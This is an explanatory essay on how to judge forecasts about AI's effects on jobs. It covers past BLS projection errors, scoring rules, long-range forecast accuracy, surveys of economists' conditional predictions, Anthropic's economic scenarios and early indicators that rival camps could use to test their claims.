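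The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) badly underestimated the growth of high-skill work in the 1980s. In 1981 it projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would account for 28 per cent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990, but they accounted for 52 per cent of the growth to 1989. It expected machine operators, labourers, farm labourers and service workers to account for 34 per cent of the growth, but they accounted for 9 per cent. The largest error was for managers, whose number grew by 57 per cent instead of the projected 20 per cent, a difference of 3.4 million people. The forecast for professionals was about 1.9 million too low when compared with the household survey that Bishop and Carter used, but the forecast for professional and technical workers combined was right when compared with the survey of employers.

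In the early 1980s, some analysts relied partly on these BLS projections to predict that computers and other new technology would fill the economy with low-skilled jobs. They were treating the projections' assumption that little would change as evidence about the effects of technology.

BLS made the opposite error with typists, whose number fell faster than it projected. In both cases the analysts got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change, as they did again with office workers after 2014.

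The Anthropic economist Maxim Massenkoff tested a much longer record of BLS forecasts in the working paper *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025). BLS has published its forecasts in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* and its predecessors since the 1940s, but the older editions mostly gave them in words, so he used a language model to turn the wording into numbers he could compare with later employment.

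Some of the old reasoning holds up well. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* quotes the 1974 edition, which forecast that shopping centres would reduce the number of deliveries truck drivers made. The 1963 edition forecast slower growth in pilot jobs because airlines would soon be flying supersonic planes.

Massenkoff found that the Handbook's forecasts were informative. Employment in the third of occupations with the highest projected growth has risen by 57 per cent over two decades, compared with 12 per cent in the third with the lowest. But forecasts based only on each occupation's growth in the previous decade would have done nearly as well. Massenkoff concludes that jobs generally disappear over decades, not years, which fits Handel's finding that few occupations have shrunk quickly.

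An average skill score over many occupations can hide a few very bad forecasts, so it is of little use to someone who trained for one of those occupations. In *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), BLS sorted occupations into categories from fast growth to decline and counted how many categories each one ended up from its projected category. Twelve were five categories away, meaning that BLS had projected much faster growth than average and the occupation shrank, or the reverse.

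### When the trend breaks

Marginal Revolution concludes from Massenkoff's paper that future predictions will probably not beat simple extrapolation by much either. That is reasonable if the future resembles the decades he studied. But an extended trend, like Nordhaus's for capital's share of income, cannot predict a break in the trend. People who predict that AI will transform office work are predicting such a break, so extrapolation's good record is only indirect evidence against them.

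Bishop and Carter's extrapolation was good overall, but it missed the slowdown in clerical job growth that microcomputers caused. By 1980 businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers, too few to affect employment in the years used to estimate the trend. After correction for unemployment, the trend implied that administrative support jobs would grow 19.7 per cent between 1980 and 1989. They grew 10.7 per cent, so the forecast was about 1.5 million jobs too high. BLS's analysts also missed the slowdown, although they had access to press coverage of computers.

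*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) measured how much the structure of US employment changed in each period since 1880 and found that 1990 to 2017 was the least disruptive. Atkinson and Wu also found unusually little disruption in recent decades. A forecasting rule tested mostly on calm decades will look more accurate than it would in more disruptive ones.

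An invented example shows how much can depend on one decade. Suppose that extending the trend gives an average error of 5 points in nine ordinary decades and 40 points in a tenth, when a new machine disrupts the trend. A forecaster who thinks hard about technology has an error of 6 in the ordinary decades, because she sometimes expects changes that don't come, and 20 in the tenth. She is less accurate than the trend in nine decades out of ten, but her average error over the century is 7.4, compared with 8.5 for the trend. If her false alarms added a little more error, so that her ordinary error was 8, her average would rise to 9.2 and the trend would be more accurate. Whether predicting breaks improves accuracy therefore depends on how rare they are and how often the forecaster predicts breaks that don't happen, and eighty years of US data contain too few breaks to estimate either number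 well.

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, puts total US employment at 176.2 million in 2035, up 3.5 per cent from 170.3 million in 2025. This forecast can be tested against a simple baseline that repeats the previous ten years' growth of 10.9 per cent. The baseline gives about 188.9 million jobs in 2035, almost 13 million more than BLS projects. BLS has good reason to depart from the trend, since the population is ageing and the labour force is growing slowly, but its last ten-year projection was too low.

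The same projections do not include a large AI shock. BLS expects professional, scientific and technical services to add 926,700 jobs, more than any sector except healthcare, partly because of demand for AI systems and advice about them. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found in *Labor market impacts of AI* that growth in the previous projections, for 2024–34, was only 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Computer programmers, the most exposed occupation at 75 per cent, would on that basis grow 4.5 percentage points less over ten years than an occupation with no exposure.

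Massenkoff and McCrory treat this link as some validation of their exposure measure, but it is weak validation because, by Massenkoff's own account, BLS projections add little information to past trends. If the most exposed occupations had already been growing more slowly for other reasons, the link would appear without being evidence about AI. The projections' reliance on past trends does make them useful as a detailed, published forecast of an economy in which AI changes little. Anyone who expects AI to change more can predict which occupations will fall short of the projections by 2034, and by how much.

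### Scoring probabilities

BLS gives a single number for each occupation without saying how sure it is. Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different kind of score, because a single outcome can rarely refute them.

The simplest check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the events she gives a 30 per cent chance will happen. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If a fifth of occupations shrink in a typical decade, a forecaster can give each one a 20 per cent chance of shrinking and be perfectly calibrated without identifying which ones are more likely to shrink.

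The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

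Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so. She can expect a worse score if she says 0 per cent to sound decisive (0.30) or 50 per cent to be safe (0.25). No other answer gives a better expected score than her real belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

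Suppose that Clara gives a 20 per cent chance that the number of paralegals will fall by a tenth by 2030, and David gives 60 per cent. If that happens, David scores 0.16 and Clara 0.64, but the evidence favours him by only three to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Clara by just two to one.

Suppose instead that they give the same two probabilities for many separate questions. The table shows how often the forecaster with the wrong probability would get the better Brier score by luck, excluding ties.

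| Questions | Clara is right, but David scores better | David is right, but Clara scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 2% |

With 20 questions, the less accurate forecaster rarely wins, but the calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about employment in 20 office occupations by 2030 are not, because one recession or one very capable AI system could settle most of them at once. Together they might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent questions. A forecaster's score on AI and jobs is much more informative if the questions cover different countries, years and outcomes.

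Skill scores work for probabilities too, with the usual rate as the baseline. Suppose 20 of 100 occupations will shrink. Forecasting a 20 per cent chance for each gives a Brier score of 0.16. A better-informed forecaster gives 25 occupations a 60 per cent chance of shrinking, and 15 of them do. She gives the other 75 about 7 per cent, and 5 of them shrink. Both forecasts are calibrated, but only hers could help someone choose a career, because it distinguishes between occupations. Her Brier score is 0.107, a third lower than the baseline's.

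### Forecasts that look further ahead

Most of the interesting questions about AI and jobs have deadlines five to twenty years away. Forecasts generally get worse as the horizon lengthens, but it is hard to establish by how much.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting probability forecasts from specialists in politics and economics. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares forecasts one or two years ahead with longer-range ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the scores, and the table converts them into more familiar units.

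| Forecasters | Horizon | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes they predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists | Mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists | Mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of experts declined towards chance five years out. The decline in the figures is gentle, and Muehlhauser had expected a steeper one. It is more striking that scores were already so low at one year. Specialists also lost their small advantage at the longer horizon, where educated outsiders predicted just as much and were slightly better calibrated. This is a reason not to give extra weight to AI developers' five-year forecasts about jobs.

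In a later tournament that Tetlock helped to run, where most questions closed within six months, ordinary participants did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. The best ones, whom he called superforecasters, were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Extrapolating from one year to ten would be unsound, but the result is compatible with skilled forecasters' accuracy declining slowly as the horizon lengthens.

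In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and his colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a fair chance, they chose things that change slowly, national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can help over decades on some questions. The mix of occupations also changes slowly, which is probably why BLS has any skill ten years ahead. But this result doesn't support predictions of sudden change, such as AI halving junior hiring.

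The accuracy of technology forecasts falls more steeply as the time horizon lengthens. For *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) collected several hundred old forecasts and checked whether each event had happened at about the predicted time. About 38 or 39 per cent of near-term forecasts succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of long-term ones. Quantitative methods such as extending a trend were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that technology always takes longer than people say.

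Forecasts about computers did better than the rest, and Albright (2002) found the same in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* He checked a 1967 list of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, compared with about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady improvement in the underlying technology, which people in 1967 could already see and extrapolate.

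"Very likely" should mean roughly 80 or 90 per cent, so Kahn and Wiener were close to calibrated about computers and badly overconfident about everything else. This is encouraging for people who forecast AI's capabilities by extending trends in computing, but it doesn't help with forecasting adoption or the effects on jobs, which have no comparably steady trend.

### Why old forecasts are so hard to score

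Muehlhauser tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but gave up on getting a useful answer from history. The most common obstacle was vague wording. A forecast from 1964 expected "many menial robot services" and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Another from the same year expected a central store of data "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, that forecast would have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

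Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and researchers whom Open Philanthropy paid to check it found two sources, neither with a figure for that year. Forecasts about occupations are even harder to check, because statisticians keep redefining the occupations. In 1983 they moved accountants from the professional group to the managerial one, so Bishop and Carter had to adjust the 1981 projections before they could score them. If AI changes office work as much as its builders expect, job titles will change too, and a forecast about "data analysts" in 2036 may refer to a category that no longer exists.

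Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so a list that is half right could reflect good judgement about hard questions or overconfidence about easy ones. Muehlhauser's example of an easy forecast is that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Hardly any of the old exercises can be compared with a naive baseline either, and he was unconvinced by Fye and colleagues' comparison with random guesses. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody had planned to check the results.

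One critic distrusts some of the scoring in the follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The researchers, who copied the method of Fye and colleagues, treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen and allowed a margin of 30 per cent of the horizon. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2 per cent in 1990. The actual share was 58.5 per cent. Most people would call that a decent forecast, but the study counted it as a failure because the share had already reached 55 per cent in 1985. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that a space network would have in 1985. The network already had them in 1972, so the study recorded an error of 13 years.

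The success rates of 38 and 14 per cent are therefore rough. The drop between them is more believable than either number, because the allowed error grows with the length of the forecast. A 30 per cent margin is six years on a twenty-year forecast and eleven months on a three-year one, so the long-range forecasters failed more often despite having a much larger margin.

### AI systems as forecasters

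AI systems can now produce thousands of forecasts cheaply, which could supply some of the independent questions that scoring needs. They have also caught up with people quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 in spring 2025.

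That result covers horizons of weeks or a few months. The tie may not hold at ten years, but it could, because human professionals have shown so little skill at that range that a model would need little to match them. A fair test is hard to arrange. Researchers can ask a model in 2026 to forecast employment in 2024, but its training data may include the outcome. They could use only models trained before the events, but then the forecast horizon cannot be much longer than the model's age.

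Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, built a benchmark from an index of US job advertisements by sector and a worldwide set of projections of how AI will change occupations. They split the data by date so that models would not simply recall the answers. Accuracy varied a lot between sectors and forecast horizons, and giving the models structured steps to follow made their forecasts more stable. The advertisements test forecasts against what employers did, but a model that matches the projections has only agreed with other forecasters, who may all be wrong about AI in the same way.

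A better long-range test would start now. BLS has published employment projections for 2035, and each occupation's growth since 2015 can be extended to the same year. Several AI systems and a panel of people could each record forecasts for the same occupations, including probabilities of decline, before any results are known. Fixing the occupational definitions in advance would avoid the problem with the accountants. The first useful scores would be available within two or three years, because BLS counts employment by occupation annually, although it doesn't project the years in between.

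## Judging a prediction before its date arrives

Before a forecast for 2030 or 2050 can be scored, readers can work out what it depends on, whether its parts are consistent with each other, and what should happen first if it is right.

One method is to ask for several forecasts instead of one. Two people may both expect the US economy to grow by 3 per cent a year, but for opposite reasons. One may think AI will improve slowly but change work a lot, while the other thinks it will improve quickly but change work little. Conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event occurs, reveal the difference.

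### Growth and work if AI improves slowly or fast

Karger and colleagues collected conditional forecasts from 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and few experts accepted. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept answers from 121. Only two of the economists came from the researchers' list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

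Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not firms use it. An ability counts only if an AI system costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
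| Research | Good literature reviews, few solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion parts | Years of work done in days to months |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as a person | Wash up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Economists' median forecast of GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

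The economists' overall forecast, without assuming any scenario, was 2.5 per cent a year. This is consistent with their forecasts for each scenario, because 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 is also about 2.5. A reader who accepts those growth forecasts but gives the rapid scenario a probability of 60 per cent, the moderate one 30 and the slow one 10 would expect growth of 3.0 per cent, only half a percentage point more.

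The economists also forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6 per cent in January 2025 and has been falling for two decades. They expected it to be 61 per cent at the start of 2030 and 58.3 per cent in 2050. In the scenario with rapid AI progress, they expected about 59 and 55 per cent for the same dates. In the slow scenario, they expected 59.2 per cent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 to AI and equate it to about 10 million lost jobs.

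There are two reasons to be careful with that number. First, participation also falls when people retire early because AI has made their savings grow, so some of the 10 million may be no worse off. Second, the researchers gave more weight to the answers of experienced and North American economists, who were under-represented among those who replied. Without the weights, the forecast is 58 per cent instead of 55.

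Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6 per cent, far below the 10 to 20 per cent Amodei warned of. They wrote that firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, that chips and power plants are in short supply, and that trade wars and an ageing population would hold back growth.

### Speed of progress or effects on the economy

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues checked this against their own survey, which had asked each economist for a low, middle and high figure, both overall and for the rapid scenario. From these figures they estimated the range of outcomes each economist expected in the rapid scenario and, by subtraction, in the other two scenarios combined.

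They then pooled all the ranges and measured the total spread, as if someone had randomly picked a pace of AI progress, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's range. The spread has four sources, and a standard formula gives the share that each contributes.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy, at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
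| Disagreement between economists about the economy, at a given pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where the economists disagree with one another about growth, disagreement over the economy counts for about 50 times as much as disagreement over the pace of AI. They did differ on the pace of AI, with a quarter giving the rapid scenario less than a 7 per cent chance and another quarter giving it more than 20. But they expected that scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in probability changes the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Their forecasts of growth within the rapid scenario differed far more, with a quarter below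 2.9 per cent and a quarter above 4.5.

The method slightly understates disagreement about pace. Because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, two economists who agree on how likely rapid progress is, but not on how likely slow and moderate progress are, appear to disagree about the economy. But the economists' growth forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, and a rough calculation suggests this accounts for about 2 of the 16.1 points.

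The result also describes only these respondents, not everyone who argues about AI. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters who expect growth of 6 to 8 per cent if AI progress is rapid and about 2 per cent otherwise. In that example, the choice of scenario explains 89 per cent of the spread. Anyone who shares Amodei's view of what very capable AI would do to the economy is closer to the invented forecasters than to the economists.

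The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed experts every month since 2025, provides a rough check on the main survey. In February 2026 it put a short version of the same questions to its members. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, twice that given by the median economist in the main survey. But the forecast of overall growth to 2030 was the same, at 2.5 per cent, and the forecast of growth in the rapid scenario was 3.0 per cent instead of 3.3.

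Better benchmark scores alone would therefore not settle the argument between these economists. A high score is evidence about the pace of AI, and they could agree about the pace and still disagree about growth and jobs. They would learn more from what happens to output, hiring and pay in firms that already have capable AI.

### Late 2026 and conditions that fail

AI has already passed part of the slow scenario, four years before the scenario's date. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take eight hours. The economists who gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance had answered by February, before METR's report.

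Robots are much further behind. The moderate scenario includes a taxi that can drive itself anywhere a person can and a robot that can unload the dishwasher in any American home. No company was selling either in late 2026.

Uneven progress makes the scenarios hard to use. In the survey, a hypothetical panel of experts votes at the end of 2030 on which one came true. If by then AI outperforms every software engineer but robots still struggle with dishes, some panellists will vote for rapid progress and others for moderate. Two economists who both forecast growth "in the rapid scenario" may also have pictured different futures. Karger and colleagues accept this but think its effect was limited. Separate conditions for software, research and robots would have avoided the problem.

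A more basic weakness of conditional forecasts is that nobody can score them if the condition fails. If the panel chooses the moderate scenario, the forecast of 3.3 per cent for rapid progress will be neither right nor wrong. By the economists' own probabilities, there is about a six in seven chance that their most interesting forecasts will never be scored. A forecaster who knows this has little reason to think hard about them and could submit a dramatic figure at no risk.

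Forecasters can make a conditional prediction checkable by choosing a condition that some people or firms are sure to meet, however AI develops. For example, they could predict that the number of junior lawyers at law firms where most staff use AI every day will fall by at least a fifth by 2028, compared with similar firms where most staff don't.

A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of what AI causes. The economists expect more growth in a world with rapid AI progress, but such a world might also have more investment, cheaper energy and fewer wars, which would help both AI and growth.

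### Updating on an early sign

An early indicator is a measurable sign, due before the final date, that is more likely if one prediction is right than if its rival is. Suppose a reader is comparing two predictions about knowledge work, one that firms will halve their hiring of beginners by May 2030 and another that this hiring will fall by a tenth at most. The reader gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, ignoring outcomes in between to keep the calculation simple.

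Before looking at any data, the reader decides to count it as a sign if hiring of beginners in the year to May 2028 is at least a quarter below its 2025 level. The probability of seeing this sign is 0.6 if firms are on the way to halving their hiring and 0.2 if they are not, since a weak economy or a faulty survey could also produce it.

Out of 100 possible futures, hiring halves in 20, and the sign appears in 12 of those. The sign also appears in 16 of the other 80. It therefore appears in 28 futures, and hiring halves in 12 of them, so seeing the sign raises the probability from 0.2 to 12/28, or about 0.43. If the sign does not appear, hiring halves in 8 of the remaining 72 futures, and the probability falls to about 0.11. Both calculations use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability using new evidence.

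The update depends on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2. A sign with a probability of 0.6 under both predictions would change nothing, even if it seemed striking. A second sign with the same ratio as the first would raise 0.43 to 0.69, but only if the two were independent. Two studies of the same payroll records, for example, would count as little more than one piece of evidence.

Recessions are the main danger, because they can produce the sign under either prediction. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a recession by May 2028, and a recession would produce the sign with probability 0.9 whichever prediction is right. Someone who sees the sign without knowing whether there has been a recession should move only from 0.2 to 0.31, while someone who knows there was none can move to 0.43.

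### Signs that rivals could accept

People on opposite sides of a prediction will trust an early sign only if neither side produces its data or can redefine it later. They also need more than one sign. Of the three camps Tawil describes, the alarmed expect AI use to rise quickly and hiring of beginners to fall, the excited expect both to rise, and the patient expect AI use to rise slowly. Hiring figures alone cannot distinguish the excited camp's prediction from the patient camp's, and usage figures alone cannot distinguish it from the alarmed camp's.

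The best published measure of generative AI use is the share of working hours in which people use it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated from a survey of workers that this share was between 1.3 and 5.4 per cent in late 2024. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected it to reach about 10 per cent by the start of 2030, or 24 per cent with rapid AI progress. Steady growth towards those figures would give roughly 7 and 11 per cent at the end of 2027, so a measurement then would give some evidence of which path AI use is following.

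| Sign | Source | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours in which people use generative AI | The survey of workers used by the St. Louis economists | People guess their own hours, and may overlook AI built into other software |
| Share of firms using AI | The Census Bureau's survey of businesses | A firm with one keen user counts the same as one that has reorganised |
| Hiring of people aged 22 to 24 into knowledge work | Current Population Survey | The sample includes few such people each month |
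| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | ADP payroll records | They cover one company's clients and don't show who uses AI |
| Labour's share of income | Bureau of Labor Statistics | It was falling long before AI |

Unemployment is left out because it is a late signal, and comparing it between occupations misses beginners who were never hired. The economists also expected it to rise by only one percentage point even with rapid AI progress.

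### Bets and joint studies

Opponents who bet on an outcome must agree on a measure and a date. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, has a charity bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who doubts that digital technology will revive growth. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in US business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth averaged about 2.2 per cent up to the end of 2025, so about 1.2 per cent a year from then on would be enough for him to win.

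The terms are clear, but the bet tests only the outcome, not the reason for it. Brynjolfsson could win because the pandemic closed inefficient firms, or lose because a financial crisis hid the gains from AI. Two people who disagree about AI would learn more from several small bets on the steps in between, such as how many hours people spend with AI and how much faster they work.

At least one disagreement between published forecasts could be turned into a bet, though nobody seems to have done so. The economists in the survey expected business and analytical jobs to grow from 20.4 per cent of the labour force in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2030. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, employment shifts away from knowledge work in all three scenarios. Their definition of knowledge work covers about three times as many people, so the two sides would first have to agree on which jobs to count, which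 would be useful even without a bet.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean, often with a neutral colleague as referee. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea, took part in one about income and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers, and in 2023 they concluded that the levelling-off applied only to the unhappiest fifth of people.

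The researchers who disagree about junior jobs could do the same. Brynjolfsson's group suspects that AI has reduced junior jobs in the United States, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no link between these jobs and firms' use of chatbots in Denmark. They could agree on a set of American firms, a measure of AI use and a date. Brynjolfsson's group would write down how much further junior employment should have fallen by then at the firms that use AI most. Humlum and Vestergaard would write down how large a gap would change their minds.

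Such projects don't always lead to agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey of economists, had people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI discuss it for weeks. Neither side changed its view much, but they did identify some evidence that would change their minds, which later researchers can look for.

### Forecasts already on the record

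The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes forecasts about US jobs on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. The median forecast is that total employment will be 1 per cent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 per cent below it in 2030 and 4 per cent below it in 2035. Anyone can register and take part. Five professional forecasters, whom the platform chose for their record on at least 75 scored questions, also have to explain their reasoning.

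These forecasts are more specific than most predictions. Each question names the government's annual count of jobs by occupation as its data source. If statisticians change the job categories, the platform will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories, which avoids a problem that spoiled many older forecasts. The forecasts also differ from exposure scores in ways that people can check. Forecasters expect the number of teachers to fall only slightly despite their high exposure, because parents want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace some warehouse workers by 2035, even though warehouse work has low exposure.

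Metaculus attributes most of the expected decline to AI, partly because BLS projects growth of about 3 per cent over the decade. That comparison is weak because the two forecasts for 2035 are about 7 points apart, and BLS's projection for 2014–24 missed total job growth by more than 6 points. A better test would be Metaculus's questions about employment if AI stops improving, but the platform has not yet compared the answers, and nobody will be able to score them unless progress stops.

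Forecasters can also revise their numbers at any time. This keeps the page up to date, but the figure for 2030 will get closer to the truth as 2030 approaches. A copy saved now would let readers judge later how good the forecasts made in 2026 were.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel solves that problem by recording dated answers. It runs for three years and surveys computer scientists, economists, people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, superforecasters, and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer each month, researchers can see who changes their mind when evidence arrives.

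Karger and colleagues also plan to compare their respondents' accuracy over time. Some of their questions can be checked soon, including those on US growth and productivity between the last quarters of 2025 and 2026, and on the annual revenue of the largest AI company at the end of 2026. The revenue question should show who underestimated demand for AI, but predicting one year's revenue well is only weak evidence that someone can forecast the labour force of 2050.

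### What Anthropic's scenarios commit it to

Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in September 2026 without saying how likely any of them is. Compared with an economy without AI, GDP by 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial one and 32.4 per cent higher in the extreme one. The range is so wide that hardly any outcome could prove the company wrong.

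The model behind the scenarios is easier to prove wrong, because it links causes to effects. Workers receive about 60 per cent of national income today. By 2030 they receive 59.4 per cent in the modest scenario, 56.1 per cent in the substantial one and 45.2 per cent in the extreme one. If AI spreads as fast as in the extreme scenario and workers' share stays near 60 per cent, the model is wrong, even though Anthropic made no prediction. It is also wrong if AI spreads as fast as in the substantial scenario and the share of people in knowledge work rises. Some of the economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

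According to Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the economic difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, but AI use diverges sooner. In their model, AI use follows an S-shaped curve from the same starting point in mid-2026 in every scenario. The equations give the share of all work tasks done with AI at any date, whether a person or the AI does most of the work.

| Scenario | Mid-2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 | Start of 2030 |
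|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30% |

Korinek and colleagues calculated their starting point by multiplying 14 per cent, their estimate of the share of tasks that AI affects, by 10 per cent, their guess at how often people use AI for those tasks. For the guess, they drew on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025.

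Workers, by contrast, reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours up to mid-2026. The fair comparison with the table is how fast each measure grows, because an hour in which someone uses AI isn't the same as an hour's work done with it. The reported share alone doesn't show that the economy is already ahead of the substantial scenario.

### A procedure for a new prediction

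A reader who meets a new prediction about AI and work can go through six steps.

1. Find the earliest full wording, and note who said it and when.
2. Decide whether the claim is about what AI can do, how many jobs are exposed, what would follow from certain assumptions, or what will happen.
3. Rewrite it with a population, a data source, a threshold, a date and a probability. If two fair versions could get different verdicts, keep both.
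4. Work out what a simple baseline would predict.
5. Pick a sign due within two years, and write down how likely it is if the claim is right and if it is wrong. Include other causes, such as a recession.
6. Save all of this, and set a date to check it.

In September 2026, Axios reported that, according to Anthropic's economists, the next year or two could show which of the three paths the economy is on. It quoted Korinek as saying that people would see in that time how quickly AI's capabilities grow, how quickly AI spreads, and how much it raises productivity.

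Korinek's own words are a better starting point than the summary because they make a narrower claim. Someone could learn how fast AI is spreading without learning what it will do to jobs. Axios also mentions that other economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

The claim is a forecast about evidence and doesn't favour any scenario. One fair version is that by September 2028, growth in AI use since mid-2026, as measured by a survey chosen now, will clearly match one scenario better than the others. Another is that employment figures will do so by then. A simple baseline is that the evidence will settle no more in the next two years than it did in the last two, when American and Danish researchers studied junior jobs and disagreed about AI's effect on them.

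The table gives the early sign for the version about use. By September 2027, use in the substantial scenario is 1.6 times as high as in the modest one. Surveys of hours already differ by about that much, so they probably won't distinguish the two scenarios by then. By September 2028 the ratio is 2.2, and the extreme scenario is well ahead of both. A survey that asks the same question throughout should be able to tell the scenarios apart by that date, and a 70 per cent chance that it will seems reasonable.

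The version about employment deserves much less, perhaps 20 per cent. The economic differences mostly come after 2027, and a recession could hide them or produce similar ones. The scenarios also differ in how much of its work AI does without a person (half in the modest scenario, nine tenths in the extreme one) and in how easily people who lose their jobs can change occupation, so two economies could use AI equally often and have very different unemployment rates.

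The date to check both is September 2028. Anyone who plans to check them should save the mid-2026 survey figures and the exact wording of the questions now, because a change in wording could look like a change in AI use.
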